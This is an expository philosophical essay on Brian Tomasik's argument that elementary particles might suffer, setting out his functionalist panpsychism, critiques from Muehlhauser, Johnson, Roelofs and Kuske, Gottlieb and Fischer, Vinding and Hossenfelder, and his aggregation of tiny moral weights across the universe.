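# Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics? Brian Tomasik's Argument and Its Critics

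## The essay and the view of consciousness behind it

Brian Tomasik writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future, always with the aim of reducing suffering. He studied computer science at Swarthmore College and worked on Bing's search results at Microsoft. He writes on his personal website that in 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on suffering in the long-run future, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to *Brian Tomasik*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he did perhaps more than anyone else to establish wild animal welfare as a field.

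Tomasik had already written about possible suffering in insects and computer programs. In an essay first written around 2014, he asked whether elementary physical events, such as two electrons repelling each other, might contain some trace of suffering, and whether there are so many of these events that the traces together matter more than everything animals and people experience.

Tomasik knew that readers might take his essay for a joke. He opens with Poe's law, the internet adage that nobody can tell a parody of extremism from the real thing unless the author signals the humour, and adds a version for consequentialism, the family of moral views that judge acts by their results. He writes that the piece is sincere, but that he wrote it to explore an idea and does not regard himself as committed to the reasoning. He first met the idea that matter might be conscious in 2006, in a paper by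 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. At the time he treated it as a bet on a small probability multiplied by an enormous amount of matter, a kind of bet he distrusts. He was persuaded in 2014, when he came to think that some version of the idea followed from things he already believed about minds.

Panpsychism is the view that some form of consciousness is present throughout the physical world, though panpsychists disagree about what consciousness is. Tomasik comes to panpsychism from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does (its inputs, inner processing and outputs), not what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that grabs attention and drives avoidance, and it would still be pain in a creature made of silicon. Tomasik is also a type-A physicalist, which means he thinks that once all the physical and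 functional facts about a brain are explained, nothing about its consciousness is left to explain. The usual comparison is with life, where biologists explained growth, metabolism and reproduction and found no further ingredient of "being alive".

This is an odd place for a panpsychist to start. Most arrive from the other side, having decided that physical explanation leaves consciousness out.

### Every process is a computation

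Tomasik (2014) begins *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, last revised in 2018, with a man on the street who hears a description of everything your brain does, down to the neurons firing and the loops between thalamus and cortex, but without words like "feeling" and "awareness". He will very likely conclude, wrongly, that the thing described is an automaton, when it is actually you. Tomasik argues that the impression of a system merely reacting "in the dark" is therefore mistaken in the one case where we know the answer. Somebody who is sure that an insect has no experience because it only reacts should be able to name what the human brain has and the insect lacks, and most people can't.

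This seems largely right as an argument against confident denial. But an unreliable intuition only leaves the question open, so the argument gives no positive reason to think that insects are conscious, let alone electrons.

Tomasik holds that consciousness is the brain's computations themselves (taking in information, working on it, choosing an action), not a further product of them. By "computation" he means only "a lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions", whether or not a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry it out. Any physical process passes from earlier conditions to later ones in a regular way, so every physical process is a computation, and he tells the reader to substitute "physical processes" for "computations" wherever the word appears.

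The claim that consciousness is a matter of computation sounds plausible when computation means something like recognising a face or weighing two plans. If it means physical processes going from one condition to the next, the claim is already panpsychism, or very nearly. Most functionalists use "computation" much more narrowly, so they can accept the first version of the claim without accepting the second. Tomasik therefore can't extend consciousness from brains to electrons by definition alone. He needs a separate argument against reserving the word "consciousness" for a narrower class of computations.

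He argues that nobody can find a principled boundary for such a class. Global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and planning to use it. Tomasik accepts this as a description of people, but the difference between local and global broadcasting is a matter of degree, and he expects the same of any other proposed cutoff. Researchers also build these theories from human cases, so the theories can interpolate between known cases but can't extrapolate to a mind with a quite different design. He considers one candidate for a sharp line, the ability to compute anything computable given enough resources, but rejects it because he sees no reason for subjectivity to depend on a technical notion from computer science.

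Tomasik's favourite comparison for consciousness is life. Viruses have genes and evolve but have no metabolism of their own, and biologists disagree about whether to call them alive. Even a rock takes in and releases energy, changes size with age and "reproduces" when it splits. Tomasik says that if he valued life for its own sake, he would end up thinking everything is slightly alive.

Tomasik does not think that particles have humanlike minds. While carrying flies out of his house in a plastic bag, he once wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, the molecular machine that moves protons across a cell membrane. He decided it was not, because seeing the flies, feeling effort and understanding the task all require machinery that a pump lacks. He also does not judge consciousness by behaviour alone. A giant lookup table that stored a human-sounding answer to every possible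 question would behave like a person, but its internal processing would be much shallower, and he thinks its consciousness would be correspondingly different and shallower.

An obvious objection is that everyone already knows from dreamless sleep what it is to be without consciousness. Tomasik replies that the sleeping brain may have a very low degree of consciousness, that the sleeper may have experiences and forget them, or that smaller systems within the brain may go on having their own alien sort of experience while the brain-wide mind is absent. He notes that the second possibility could in principle be investigated. The others would be hard to test by experiment.

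Tomasik would not be much troubled by that, because he doesn't think panpsychism is a hypothesis in the ordinary sense. He calls it an attribution on our part, "a kind of poetry", and he proposes that we decide how widely to apply the word "consciousness" by consulting our ethical sentiments, calling a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern for it. This reverses the order a reader probably expects, which is to find out whether a creature is conscious and then conclude that it matters. If concern sets the degree of consciousness, nobody can cite an electron's consciousness as a reason for concern about electrons. The only reason left is the resemblance between electrons and minds, and people may feel differently about the same resemblance.

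### The other kind of panpsychism

Philosophers who discuss panpsychism today usually mean a different doctrine. Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes matter only by what it does. Mass, for example, shows up as resistance to acceleration, and charge as attraction and repulsion. Russellian panpsychists add that something must be doing all this, and that its inner nature is consciousness. On this view, consciousness is a real ingredient of the world, and whether an electron has it doesn't depend on how anyone chooses to use words.

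Tomasik thinks the whole project is wrongheaded. He argues that if matter has such an inner nature (philosophers call it a "quiddity") and it affects how matter behaves, then a complete account of structure and function already includes it. If it has no effect, it explains nothing physical, like a soul that never affects the body. He admits that one could make a similar argument against the existence of physics over and above its mathematical description, and that he is more confused about that question than about consciousness.

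Russellian panpsychists must also explain how the tiny experiences of billions of particles add up to the single experience of a person, which they call the combination problem. To Tomasik this sounds a lot like the original puzzle of how physical parts produce experience at all. His own version of panpsychism doesn't build minds out of smaller feelings. The philosopher Philip Goff imagines a woman called Clare and objects that her particles' experiences would be nothing like the experience we attribute to her. Tomasik answers that Clare as a whole performs one computation while her parts perform others, and that each has the consciousness that goes with what it does. Goff grants that functionalists would reject his argument.

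On the Russellian view, there is a fact about whether an electron feels anything, even if nobody can ever discover it. Tomasik holds that someone who knew all the physics would have no further fact to find and would only have to decide how broadly to apply the concept of consciousness. It is therefore risky to cite people who hold one view in support of the other, as Tomasik sometimes does.

### Support from elsewhere

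In the essay on physics, Tomasik cites several well-known thinkers in support, including David Chalmers. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers suggested that even a thermostat might have experience, and that if it does, experience is probably everywhere, since every causal interaction carries information. He offered this as speculation, and he also believes that experience is something beyond physical function, which Tomasik denies. The passage therefore shows that a careful philosopher can accept that a line of reasoning may lead to conscious thermostats without treating this as a refutation, but it can't show that a type-A physicalist such as Tomasik should accept the same reasoning.

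Hilary Putnam is a more surprising ally. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he proved that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, which is a list of abstract states with rules for moving between them. Suppose we watch a rock for three minutes. It is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because the outside world keeps affecting it. To match it to an automaton that runs through the states A, B, A, we can define "A" as any state the rock was in during the first or third minute and "B" as any state it was in during the second. Under those definitions, the rock has gone through A, B, A. A longer list of definitions would do the same for an automaton of any size.

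Putnam meant this to refute functionalism, since if everything has every functional organisation, functional organisation can't be what distinguishes minds. Tomasik says that a functionalist can accept the theorem and conclude that simple systems have some degree of mental life. Taken at face value, though, the theorem implies far more, because the rock completely realises both the automaton for agony and the automaton for bliss. Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical theory of experience, argued against Tomasik that shaking a bag of popcorn simulates somebody being tortured under one interpretation of the moving kernels but not under another. To conclude that the rock has only a *small* amount of mind, one has to give the contrived interpretations very little weight, and the conclusion then rests on that weighting rather than on the theorem.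 Chalmers objects that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do, whereas a real implementation must also fix what the system would have done had it been in a different state. If that is the right standard, the rock doesn't implement the automaton at all.

Ned Block objected that functionalists have to choose between chauvinism, which denies minds to beings that have them, and liberalism, which attributes them to things that don't. His best-known example was the population of China, linked by radio to reproduce the functional organisation of one human brain. Tomasik readily accepts the charge and calls himself a liberal functionalist. His reply is consistent, but it supports the case for minds in fundamental physics less than it seems to. A liberal functionalist can attribute a mind to Block's nation because it has a mind's full organisation in unusual materials, and still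 deny one to an electron, which has nothing remotely like that organisation.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together constrain its past and future states more than they would separately. A number called Φ (phi) measures this extent. Tomasik notes that even a hydrogen ion has a Φ above zero, and elsewhere he says the same of a metal ball. He is probably wrong about the ball, because Tononi holds that among overlapping systems only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, so a mere heap of atoms has no experience as a heap. By the same rule, the particles inside a conscious brain system have no experience of their own, whereas Tomasik wants to count both the parts and the whole. Tononi is also not a functionalist, since on his theory an ordinary digital computer could perfectly simulate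 a brain and have almost no consciousness.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that, under integrated information theory, some trivial mathematical operations that existing computers could run would score higher than a human brain. Aaronson took this to refute the theory. Tomasik agrees that it points to a flaw, but adds that others might conclude that consciousness is more abundant than we thought. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which designed experiments jointly with advocates of rival theories, reported in *Nature* that it had tested 256 people and had not found the sustained synchronisation at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory predicted. Some of global workspace theory's predictions also failed in the study. The same year, a large group of researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that integrated information theory is unscientific, and its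 defenders replied. All of that concerns human brains, and no experiment yet bears on the hydrogen ion.

### Does everything fit the concept a little?

Tomasik also has an independent argument. He treats "consciousness" as a cluster in a space of possible things, where each dimension is a feature such as memory, learning or the ability to monitor one's own states. Typical conscious beings are near the centre of the cluster, and everything else is farther away. Since no distance is infinite, Tomasik concludes that everything resembles the centre to some nonzero degree. He makes an exception for concepts that divide the basic constituents of the world strictly in two, such as matter and antimatter.

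Tomasik defended this view in October 2016 in a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, who was investigating which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), they agreed on a great deal. Both were physicalists and functionalists, and both expected consciousness to have many dimensions and no sharp boundary. They disagreed about whether a thing's degree of consciousness can be zero. Muehlhauser thought a system has no consciousness until certain features interact in the right way, while Tomasik thought each feature just makes the system fit the concept of consciousness better.

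Muehlhauser's counterexample was a person fond of contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine. Nobody would tell this person that a sea slug is contemporary Ukrainian brutalism "at least a little bit", and that they should therefore be slightly fond of sea slugs. The concept of furniture is also vague, but an electron is not slightly furniture. If it were, everything would be a little bit of everything, and panpsychism would be an uninformative special case of what Muehlhauser called "pan-everythingism about everything".

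A little mathematics helps to locate the disagreement. Write *d* for a thing's distance from the centre of the concept. In the conversation, fit was the inverse of distance:

fit = 1/*d*

This gets smaller and smaller as *d* grows but never reaches zero. Now consider another rule, where *r* is some fixed radius:

fit = 1 − *d*/*r* when *d* is less than *r*, and 0 otherwise

The second rule is also graded, with no sudden jump, but fit falls to zero at distance *r*. A finite distance guarantees fit above zero only under the first rule, so one has to choose a rule before the finiteness of the distances can settle anything. Tomasik could fairly ask where *r* comes from, and Muehlhauser would have no exact answer. But doubt about where fit reaches zero is no reason to think that it never does, and an electron may lie far beyond any value of *r* that anyone would seriously propose.

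Tomasik replied that ordinary speech is a poor guide because nothing in it depends on how we classify remote cases. But a maximiser, an agent that tries to bring about as much of something as it can, has to classify them. An agent that maximises tables must decide how much an electron counts as a table. If the answer is anything above zero, it might choose a sufficiently vast number of electrons over one ordinary table (Tomasik picked a number too large for ordinary exponents to express). Likewise, a maximiser of Ukrainian brutalism might favour sea slugs, given enough of them. Tomasik argued that someone who wants to minimise suffering also can't leave the edge cases undecided.

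That is a good reason to face the question, but it doesn't favour either answer. A table maximiser that scores electrons at exactly zero has a usable rule. Augustine Lee had earlier raised much the same objection with Tomasik, pointing out that a car drives but its steering wheel has no "drive"-ness of its own. Tomasik called this a valid point and allowed that we might want to attribute less to simple physics. He added only that the operations we call consciousness seem to him more varied and more fundamental than driving.

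How much the disagreement matters in practice depends on how fit translates into moral weight, meaning how much a thing's welfare counts compared with a human's. Open Philanthropy gives illustrative figures for fit on Tomasik's view of perhaps 99% for a human and something like 0.01% for an electron. Tomasik does not equate moral weight with fit. If he did, about ten thousand electrons would count for as much as one person, and since a human body contains more than 10^27 atoms, a person's electrons would together matter at least 10^23 times as much as the person. He gave no number for an electron's moral weight, but the notes describe a "moral care function" that favours complex systems and may fall off very steeply as complexity declines. If it falls steeply enough, and especially if he were to cut it off below some tiny value, his practical judgements could be close to Muehlhauser's. Without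 the cut-off, the agreement is fragile, because enough particles with any weight above zero would together outweigh a human.

### "Injustice" among particles

Johnson criticized the same step from the opposite philosophical position. Muehlhauser shared Tomasik's functionalism, whereas Johnson thinks that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, is a real and precise property that science could one day measure, as it measures charge. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that Tomasik was inconsistent in treating "suffering" as a fuzzy human construct like "injustice" and yet applying it to places where no human ever used the word. Johnson said we could equally claim that protons oppress electrons, or that "there's injustice in fundamental physics", and he called this obvious nonsense because it uses perfectly good words in a setting where they break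 down.

Tomasik answered that it was not nonsense. If justice were his fundamental goal, he said, he would wonder how far to extend it to simpler cases. As an example, he mentioned his earlier discussion of computer scheduling algorithms, which decide which program gets the processor next, so one might ask whether they are fair. He then conceded that "suffering" loses much of its meaning when applied to fundamental physics, but he cares about whether enough of the concept is left to engage our sympathies "ever so slightly".

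Tomasik conceded more than his joking tone suggests. Johnson had complained that a definition which allows for anything is not a definition, and Tomasik didn't produce a stricter one. He replied that people campaign against obscenity and injustice without precise definitions. That is true, but campaigners usually agree on a core of clear cases, and electrons are far from being a clear case of suffering. When asked, in effect, what would make an attribution of suffering correct, he answered, half in jest, "whatever Brian says is suffering". He also accepted that the choice is arbitrary in at least some senses, and saw no contradiction in wanting very much for other people to choose as he does. By that standard, a reader who feels no sympathy for two electrons moving apart has not overlooked any fact. Tomasik can still try to change that reader's mind by describing the electrons' behavior in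 a way that brings out its likeness to an animal avoiding harm.

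## Whether the behaviour of particles could amount to suffering

Even if electrons are faintly conscious, they might never suffer. In *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) describe an imaginary subject called Grey, whose only experience is of seeing a still, uniform grey field. If this experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, Grey is conscious without valence, and an electron might be like Grey.

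Tomasik's main answer is that "suffering" and "happiness" are graded concepts, like "consciousness", so anyone who accepts his argument about degrees of fit for consciousness should also accept it for suffering and happiness. In his essay on physics, published on his website Reducing Suffering, he accepts Muehlhauser's mocking phrase "pan-everythingism" as a fair description of his view, at least for broad concepts. He adds that the view implies "pansufferingism", "panbeautyism" and the doctrine that everything is alive.

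Tomasik reasons that an electron fits the concept of suffering slightly because nothing is infinitely far from that concept. By the same reasoning, an electron also fits the concept of bliss slightly. To argue for suffering in particular, he has to look at what particles do.

### The stove and the protons

Tomasik compares a hand pulling back by reflex from a hot stovetop with two nearby protons repelling each other because both have positive charge. Described abstractly enough, both follow the same rule of withdrawing when a certain condition holds. He grants that the processes underlying the hand's reflex are vastly more complex.

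The reflex is an awkward example for his purpose. It runs through the spinal cord, and the hand usually starts to move before the person feels anything. People with a severed spinal cord can show the same kind of reflex in their legs, where they feel no pain. So the hand and the protons share only the movement away, which can happen without pain.

Tomasik expects readers to say that they don't care about unconscious reflexes or protons. He therefore also considers the effects that a burn has throughout the brain, which make it "neurally famous" and so more conscious. He suggests that the repulsion of two protons could similarly become "physically famous" if it affected many neighbouring systems and left lasting traces, or "memories", from which physicists could later work out that it had happened.

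But the two kinds of fame have very different effects. Someone who burns a hand on a stove holds the hand under cold water, remembers what happened and takes more care next time. The traces of a proton's movement may last for years in a detector, but they don't change how the proton responds to the next proton. If lasting effects on the surroundings were enough, a step on soft ground would be more like a pain than a step on rock, because it leaves a footprint. Tomasik could accept this as a difference of degree, but it is hard to see why it should affect how much sympathy anyone feels.

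He makes the same comparison for electrons, using a term from physiology. If "nociception" means "noticing and avoiding some stimulus", he writes, then electrons very crudely engage in it when they avoid other electrons. He says the particles that carry the electromagnetic force bring an electron information about its neighbour, which "motivates it" to move away. Physiologists use the word more narrowly, for the nervous system's detection of stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. They also distinguish it from pain, because it continues in patients under general anaesthetic. One electron can't damage another, so Tomasik's definition leaves out the harm that makes nociception morally interesting.

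Tomasik also considers attraction. He quotes a popular account of force carriers in which photons act like love notes between a proton and an electron and like hate mail between two electrons, but says he isn't sure there is any substantive moral difference between the two cases. He suggests that a net force of any kind may indicate that a particle is dissatisfied with its current state and seeks to change it. One of his readers, Barry Kort, described a transistor similarly, saying that some of its electrons have no low-energy place to rest and wander about "homeless".

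The suggestion about net force gives different results depending on which theory one uses to count forces. In Newton's physics, the forces on an apple hanging from a branch cancel out, while a falling apple has a net force on it, so the falling apple would be dissatisfied. In general relativity, gravity isn't a force. The falling apple moves freely, while the branch holds the hanging apple off its free path, so the hanging apple would be dissatisfied instead.

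### Fleeing, seeking or neither

In *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, the philosophers Roelofs and Kuske (2024) quote Tomasik's passage on nociception and think it stretches the notion, perhaps too far to persuade. But they take the underlying method seriously, because we all know pleasure and suffering at first hand, so even a panpsychist can give some credit to our ordinary sense of which things act as though they have them. The question is then whether electrons act that way.

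Roelofs and Kuske answer with an argument from symmetry, that nothing in a particle's motion favours one description of its feelings over the others. Two electrons moving apart might be escaping the pain of being close, seeking the pleasure of being far away, or enjoying the sensation of moving under a force. If the forces on a particle balance, it might be blissfully content or torturously frustrated. Tomasik himself half-jokingly calls the resting position of a magnetically levitated train a "happy" equilibrium.

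Gottlieb and Fischer make much the same point with eels. If eels avoided one another, we might reasonably infer that they found closeness unpleasant, because we know something about how eels evolved and how their bodies work, but we have no such background knowledge about electrons.

Roelofs and Kuske see two ways to interpret the symmetry. One is that electrons are always either suffering or enjoying themselves and we can't tell which. The other is that electrons behave too simply to fit either pattern, which is some evidence that they feel neither. They say we have a better basis for telling pleasure from displeasure when a system integrates several drives and trades them off, as brains do well. A hungry rat, for instance, may cross an electrified grid to reach food that a well-fed rat leaves alone, and it is hard to describe this without treating the shock as a drawback and the food as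 a benefit.

Tomasik could object that particles integrate their inputs too. He says that even a metal ball takes in the forces on it, computes their sum and moves accordingly. But the ball always adds forces by the same fixed rule. It doesn't accept more of one force in exchange for another, and its response to a force doesn't weaken as some need is met. The sum therefore doesn't help us tell which forces are bad.

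Tomasik concedes most of this. Besides his doubt about attraction and repulsion, he says later in the essay that processes resembling aversion and processes resembling seeking should roughly balance, at least until more is known. He thinks a typical person would be about as likely to judge that happiness outweighs suffering in physics as the reverse.

Tomasik also can't easily say that electrons are secretly in pain, because on his view there is no hidden fact of that kind. If an electron's behaviour fits "fleeing pain" and "seeking pleasure" equally well, then the electron has a trace of both. Tomasik would count equal traces as bad overall because he is a negative-leaning consequentialist, who gives suffering more weight than happiness.

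Another way around this problem would be to treat all striving as suffering, whether toward something or away from it. Tomasik mentions that some Buddhists would do so, and that Schopenhauer saw even electricity and gravity as forms of an endless, painful will. This removes the need to tell fleeing from seeking, but one still has to say what the electron strives for. Its path is the same whether it wants to get away from its neighbour or wants to carry on in a straight line, as bodies do when no force acts on them, and is thwarted by the repulsion.

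### If human pain comes from particles

Gottlieb and Fischer give an argument for valence in electrons that doesn't depend on behaviour. They assume that Russellian panpsychism is true. This view appeals partly because it promises to explain human consciousness without gaps. On this view, someone who knew what a person's particles experience and how they are arranged could, in principle, work out what the person feels.

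Suppose Jane sees pinkish and yellowish stripes in a sunset. Her electrons' experiences can be simpler than hers, but not so simple that hers couldn't be derived from them. If she falls down a flight of stairs and suffers a compound fracture, her pain must be derivable from micro-experiences too, and Gottlieb and Fischer aren't sure how it could be unless those experiences have some valence of their own. A panpsychist might reply that unpleasantness can be reduced to something else, such as the desire for an experience to stop. But people usually become Russellian panpsychists because they think attempts to reduce experience fail, so it would be odd for them to rely on such a reduction here.

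Gottlieb and Fischer also assume that any being whose life can go better or worse has moral standing, that is, it matters morally for its own sake. So if Russellian panpsychism is true, electrons plausibly have moral standing. Electrons might have it even without valence, because some theories of welfare hold that knowledge is good for whoever has it, and some philosophers count experience itself as a kind of knowledge. If both views are right, even Grey has a little welfare.

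One might still hope that an electron's welfare is trivially small. Gottlieb and Fischer analyse a being's capacity for welfare into two parts, which amount roughly to a product:

capacity for welfare = welfare range × lifespan

A being's welfare range is how much welfare it can have at one time. An electron's range may be tiny, but electrons last as long as the universe, and on one panpsychist account they have experiences continuously. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that if electrons can have any welfare, they can have vastly more over their existence than humans can.

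The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or roughly 170 million human lifetimes of eighty years. An electron that has existed for all that time has had a greater capacity for welfare than a person if its range of welfare is more than about one 170-millionth of a human's. If its range is a trillion times smaller than that, the electron needs to last a trillion times longer. So "any welfare at all" is enough only if electrons last forever, which they may, since nobody has ever seen one decay. But capacity is only an upper limit, and doesn't measure how well or badly an electron's existence actually goes.

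Gottlieb and Fischer also consider whether electrons might count for less because they are replaceable. A rosemary bush is replaceable because a new one can make up for its loss, but a child is not. If a child is irreplaceable because it has its own point of view on the world, Russellian panpsychists have to say the same of an electron. If being irreplaceable instead requires self-consciousness, infants are probably replaceable, which is hard to accept. Some theorists also hold that every experience includes a minimal awareness of self, in which case electrons might be irreplaceable on this view too.

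The weak point is the step from Jane's pain to her electrons. Roelofs and Kuske reply that valence might arise from an arrangement of elements that lack it, though they might resemble it in some way. They borrow from Freud, who thought the mind has to "bind" raw excitations before the drive toward pleasure and away from pain can govern them. Freud's idea doesn't explain how valence would arise, and a panpsychist who wants no gaps still has to explain that.

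However, panpsychists already need similar explanations for other experiences. Electrons have only a few basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin, while people have experiences of garlic, trumpets and embarrassment. Unless each of these experiences is already present in particles, a few simple qualities must combine to produce many others. Someone who accepts that the experience of garlic arises this way needs a special reason to deny that pain does too. Gottlieb and Fischer mention a proposal that feelings of good and bad are the most basic experiences, which would be such a reason if true.

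Tomasik cannot rely on any of this, because he expects to explain pain by what it does. Unless the kind of panpsychism he rejects is true, the argument cannot show that electrons have moral standing.

The philosopher Keith Frankish objects to drawing any moral conclusions from panpsychism. In a symposium with Yujin Nagasawa, *Panpsychism* (2021), he argues that panpsychists have "depsychologized" consciousness, defining it by how it feels and not by what it does in a creature's mental life. He thinks this leaves them unable to explain why consciousness should matter to us. Roelofs and Kuske quote him as saying, "A property so ubiquitous cannot in itself have any ethical significance."

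Taken literally, this is too hasty, because agony would be no less bad if every living creature felt it. Frankish has a stronger argument if he means that a property shared by people, stones and electrons can't be what makes a person matter and a stone not. Roelofs and Kuske doubt that many panpsychists will give up the link between consciousness and ethics, since the panpsychists' own case rests on consciousness being deep and important. Many could keep the link by saying that only valenced experience confers moral standing. Morozov (2025), in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, considers this one of four replies open to panpsychists and finds none of them decisive. One difficulty he discusses is that "Vulcans", imaginary beings who feel neither pleasure nor pain but reflect on life and pursue long-term goals, still seem to matter.

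Frankish's criticism hardly applies to Tomasik, who never separated consciousness from function. In his view, consciousness varies with what a system does, so it can exist everywhere to some degree and still be much greater in a person than in a stone.

### People who feel no pain

In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Magnus Vinding points to people with rare genetic conditions who seem to feel no pain, or no suffering of any kind. Their brains contain as many particles as anyone else's, along with countless chemical reactions and electrical signals. Vinding infers that such processes aren't sufficient for suffering. He adds that any moment in which an ordinary person is free from significant suffering is evidence of the same kind, so the argument doesn't depend on rare conditions.

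The obvious reply is that these brains may contain suffering that the person cannot access. Vinding answers that the processes a person can access also consist of particles, so if suffering were a generic feature of particles, it should appear in those processes.

This doesn't quite answer the reply. A person can be aware of what a large group of neurons is doing together without being aware of a single electron in one of them, just as a crowd's cheering is no evidence that nobody in it has a toothache. Tomasik treats the consciousness of a whole as separate from that of its parts, so his view predicts what Vinding describes. The example of a pain-free person therefore shows only that particles aren't enough to make *the person* suffer, and Tomasik never claimed they were.

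The argument is more effective against Russellian panpsychists who think that a person's experience is literally composed of the experiences of particles. If some of the particles' experiences are painful, these panpsychists have to explain why the person's experience so often isn't. Perhaps pleasant and unpleasant experiences cancel out, or perhaps their arrangement matters more than the experiences themselves. A panpsychist who gives the second answer comes close to admitting that the arrangement could produce valence by itself.

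Vinding's other argument is that suffering in animals depends on specific genes and neural structures. In the best-known condition that illustrates this, a mutation disables a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need, so injuries don't hurt, though touch remains largely normal. Vinding reasons that if matter could suffer easily, we should expect suffering to occur in a much wider range of structures. He compares suffering with the experience of wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert in order to share it with one's Instagram followers. Nobody feels obliged to be agnostic about whether electrons have this experience, because we know how much machinery it requires. He grants that suffering is a far broader category, but thinks we overlook how much machinery it requires too.

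This argument also has a gap, because all the evidence comes from animals that can report or show pain. Researchers can find out which nerves a person needs to feel pain, but the same methods would never detect pain in something that can't express it. The argument therefore fails to show that electrons certainly don't suffer. It works better as an estimate of how much electrons differ from the cases we understand. Vinding asks for at least a remote analogue of the structures involved in animal suffering, and Tomasik can offer only a force followed by movement, which is found in everything that moves.

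### What particle collisions reveal

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks experiments have already settled the matter. She argues this in *Electrons don't think* (2019), a post on the blog Backreaction that criticises panpsychism in general, not Tomasik specifically.

She starts from the standard model of particle physics, which lists 25 elementary particles and distinguishes them by a few properties called quantum numbers. An electron has a charge of −1 and a spin of either +1/2 or −1/2. The number of particles of a given type that physicists expect from a collision depends on how many variants of that particle exist, because collisions produce all of them whether or not anybody can tell them apart. A hidden property with two values would roughly double that number. Quarks, for example, come in three variants, which physicists call colours, and when electrons and positrons annihilate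 each other they produce quarks about three times as often as they would if there were only one colour.

Hossenfelder says that a conscious thing must at least be able to change, since "It's hard to have an inner life with only one thought." If electrons had changeable inner states beyond the known ones, there would be more variants of the electron, and collisions would produce more electrons than the standard model predicts. Collisions don't produce these extra electrons, so she concludes that electrons aren't conscious.

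She considers three ways physicists can usually add something new to the standard model without contradicting experiments. New particles might be too heavy to have been produced so far, or interact too weakly to be detected, but neither possibility applies to a particle as familiar as the electron. The third possibility is that electrons consist of smaller parts, bound so tightly that no experiment has yet separated them. Such an electron could have inner states, but reaching them would take far more energy than is available in a "soft and wet" human brain, so they couldn't contribute to human consciousness.

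Philip Goff replied in the comments, and again six days later on his own blog, Conscience and Consciousness, in *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* He argued that she had misunderstood the view. Russellian panpsychists think that an electron's mass, charge and spin *are* forms of consciousness, not that the electron has consciousness in addition to them. On their view, physics describes only how these properties behave. Goff compared this to an economic model in which one symbol stands for labour. The work that people do isn't an extra quantity missing from the equations, because the symbol already refers to it. In the same way, panpsychism adds no new variants for a collision to produce.

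This answers the objection, and Hossenfelder more or less accepts the answer in the comments on Backreaction. She wrote that if panpsychism is just particle physics plus the word "conscious", with no consequences, she finds it silly but has nothing to object to. Her argument does refute any panpsychism that gives electrons additional inner states.

However, Goff's reply is a problem for anyone who thinks electrons suffer when they repel each other. Without additional states, an electron's inner experience can change only if its physical properties do, and its mass and charge never change. If its valence belongs to those properties, the electron feels the same whether another electron is repelling it or it is drifting through empty space. It might be permanently miserable or content, but repulsion wouldn't cause it to suffer.

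Tomasik holds that every thought and feeling has an observable physical correlate, so he doesn't posit hidden states. He describes an electron's ordinary, measurable motion as crude avoidance, so collision data could never count against that description. He also doesn't have to accept that an electron can't change, because its position, velocity and distance from the nearest proton change all the time.

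Those changes, though, are mostly changes in the electron's relations to other things. Physicists treat electrons as identical, so swapping two of them produces no new situation. After a repulsion, an electron moves differently and its spin may have flipped, but nothing else about it can record what happened, so it cannot hold a memory of the encounter or a lasting preference about the next one. A large collection of particles can hold both, so someone looking for traces of suffering in simple matter has more reason to look in groups of particles than in single ones.

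## How tiny weights add up across the universe and its future

Even if an atom can suffer in some sense, nobody supposes that it suffers much. Tomasik's case for caring about atoms therefore depends on aggregation, which means adding many small harms into one total that can be compared with other totals.

### Counting atoms today

In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik counts roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe, against 10^30 bacteria, 10^19 insects and 10^10 humans on Earth. Write *w* for the moral weight of one atom, with a human as 1. The atoms and the humans matter equally when

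10^80 × *w* = 10^10

so the break-even weight is 10^-70. If an atom weighs any more than that, atoms together outweigh humanity.

This compares the atoms of the whole observable universe with the people of one planet, but adding people on other planets would change little. If each of some 10^23 stars had ten billion inhabitants, the break-even weight would rise only to 10^-47. Weights that people would ordinarily call negligible are far larger than either figure. If an atom matters a trillion trillion times less than a person, its weight is 10^-24, and on Tomasik's count the atoms together outweigh the people of Earth by a factor of 10^46.

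Tomasik allows that weight may fall steeply for simpler systems, which could avoid this result without giving any system zero weight. Suppose the weight halves with every atom removed from a brain. A human brain has about 1.4 × 10^26 atoms, so a single atom would have a weight of about 10^(−4 × 10^25) relative to the brain, and all the atoms in the observable universe together would count for almost nothing compared with one person.

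Tomasik lists the number of atoms first among what he calls "several weak arguments". Another is that atomic events happen much faster than anything in a brain, so we might "poetically" credit atoms with a higher clock speed and more moral weight per second. In the old picture of the hydrogen atom, the electron circles the nucleus in about 10^-16 seconds, while a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. But in quantum mechanics, an undisturbed hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state doesn't change over time, so it has no orbits to count. Tomasik adds that most ordinary matter is plasma, which is very active inside stars, though he doesn't know whether the plasma between galaxies is as active. Most ordinary matter is in that intergalactic plasma, which is mostly less active because it is so thin that a particle can travel for years without a significant collision.

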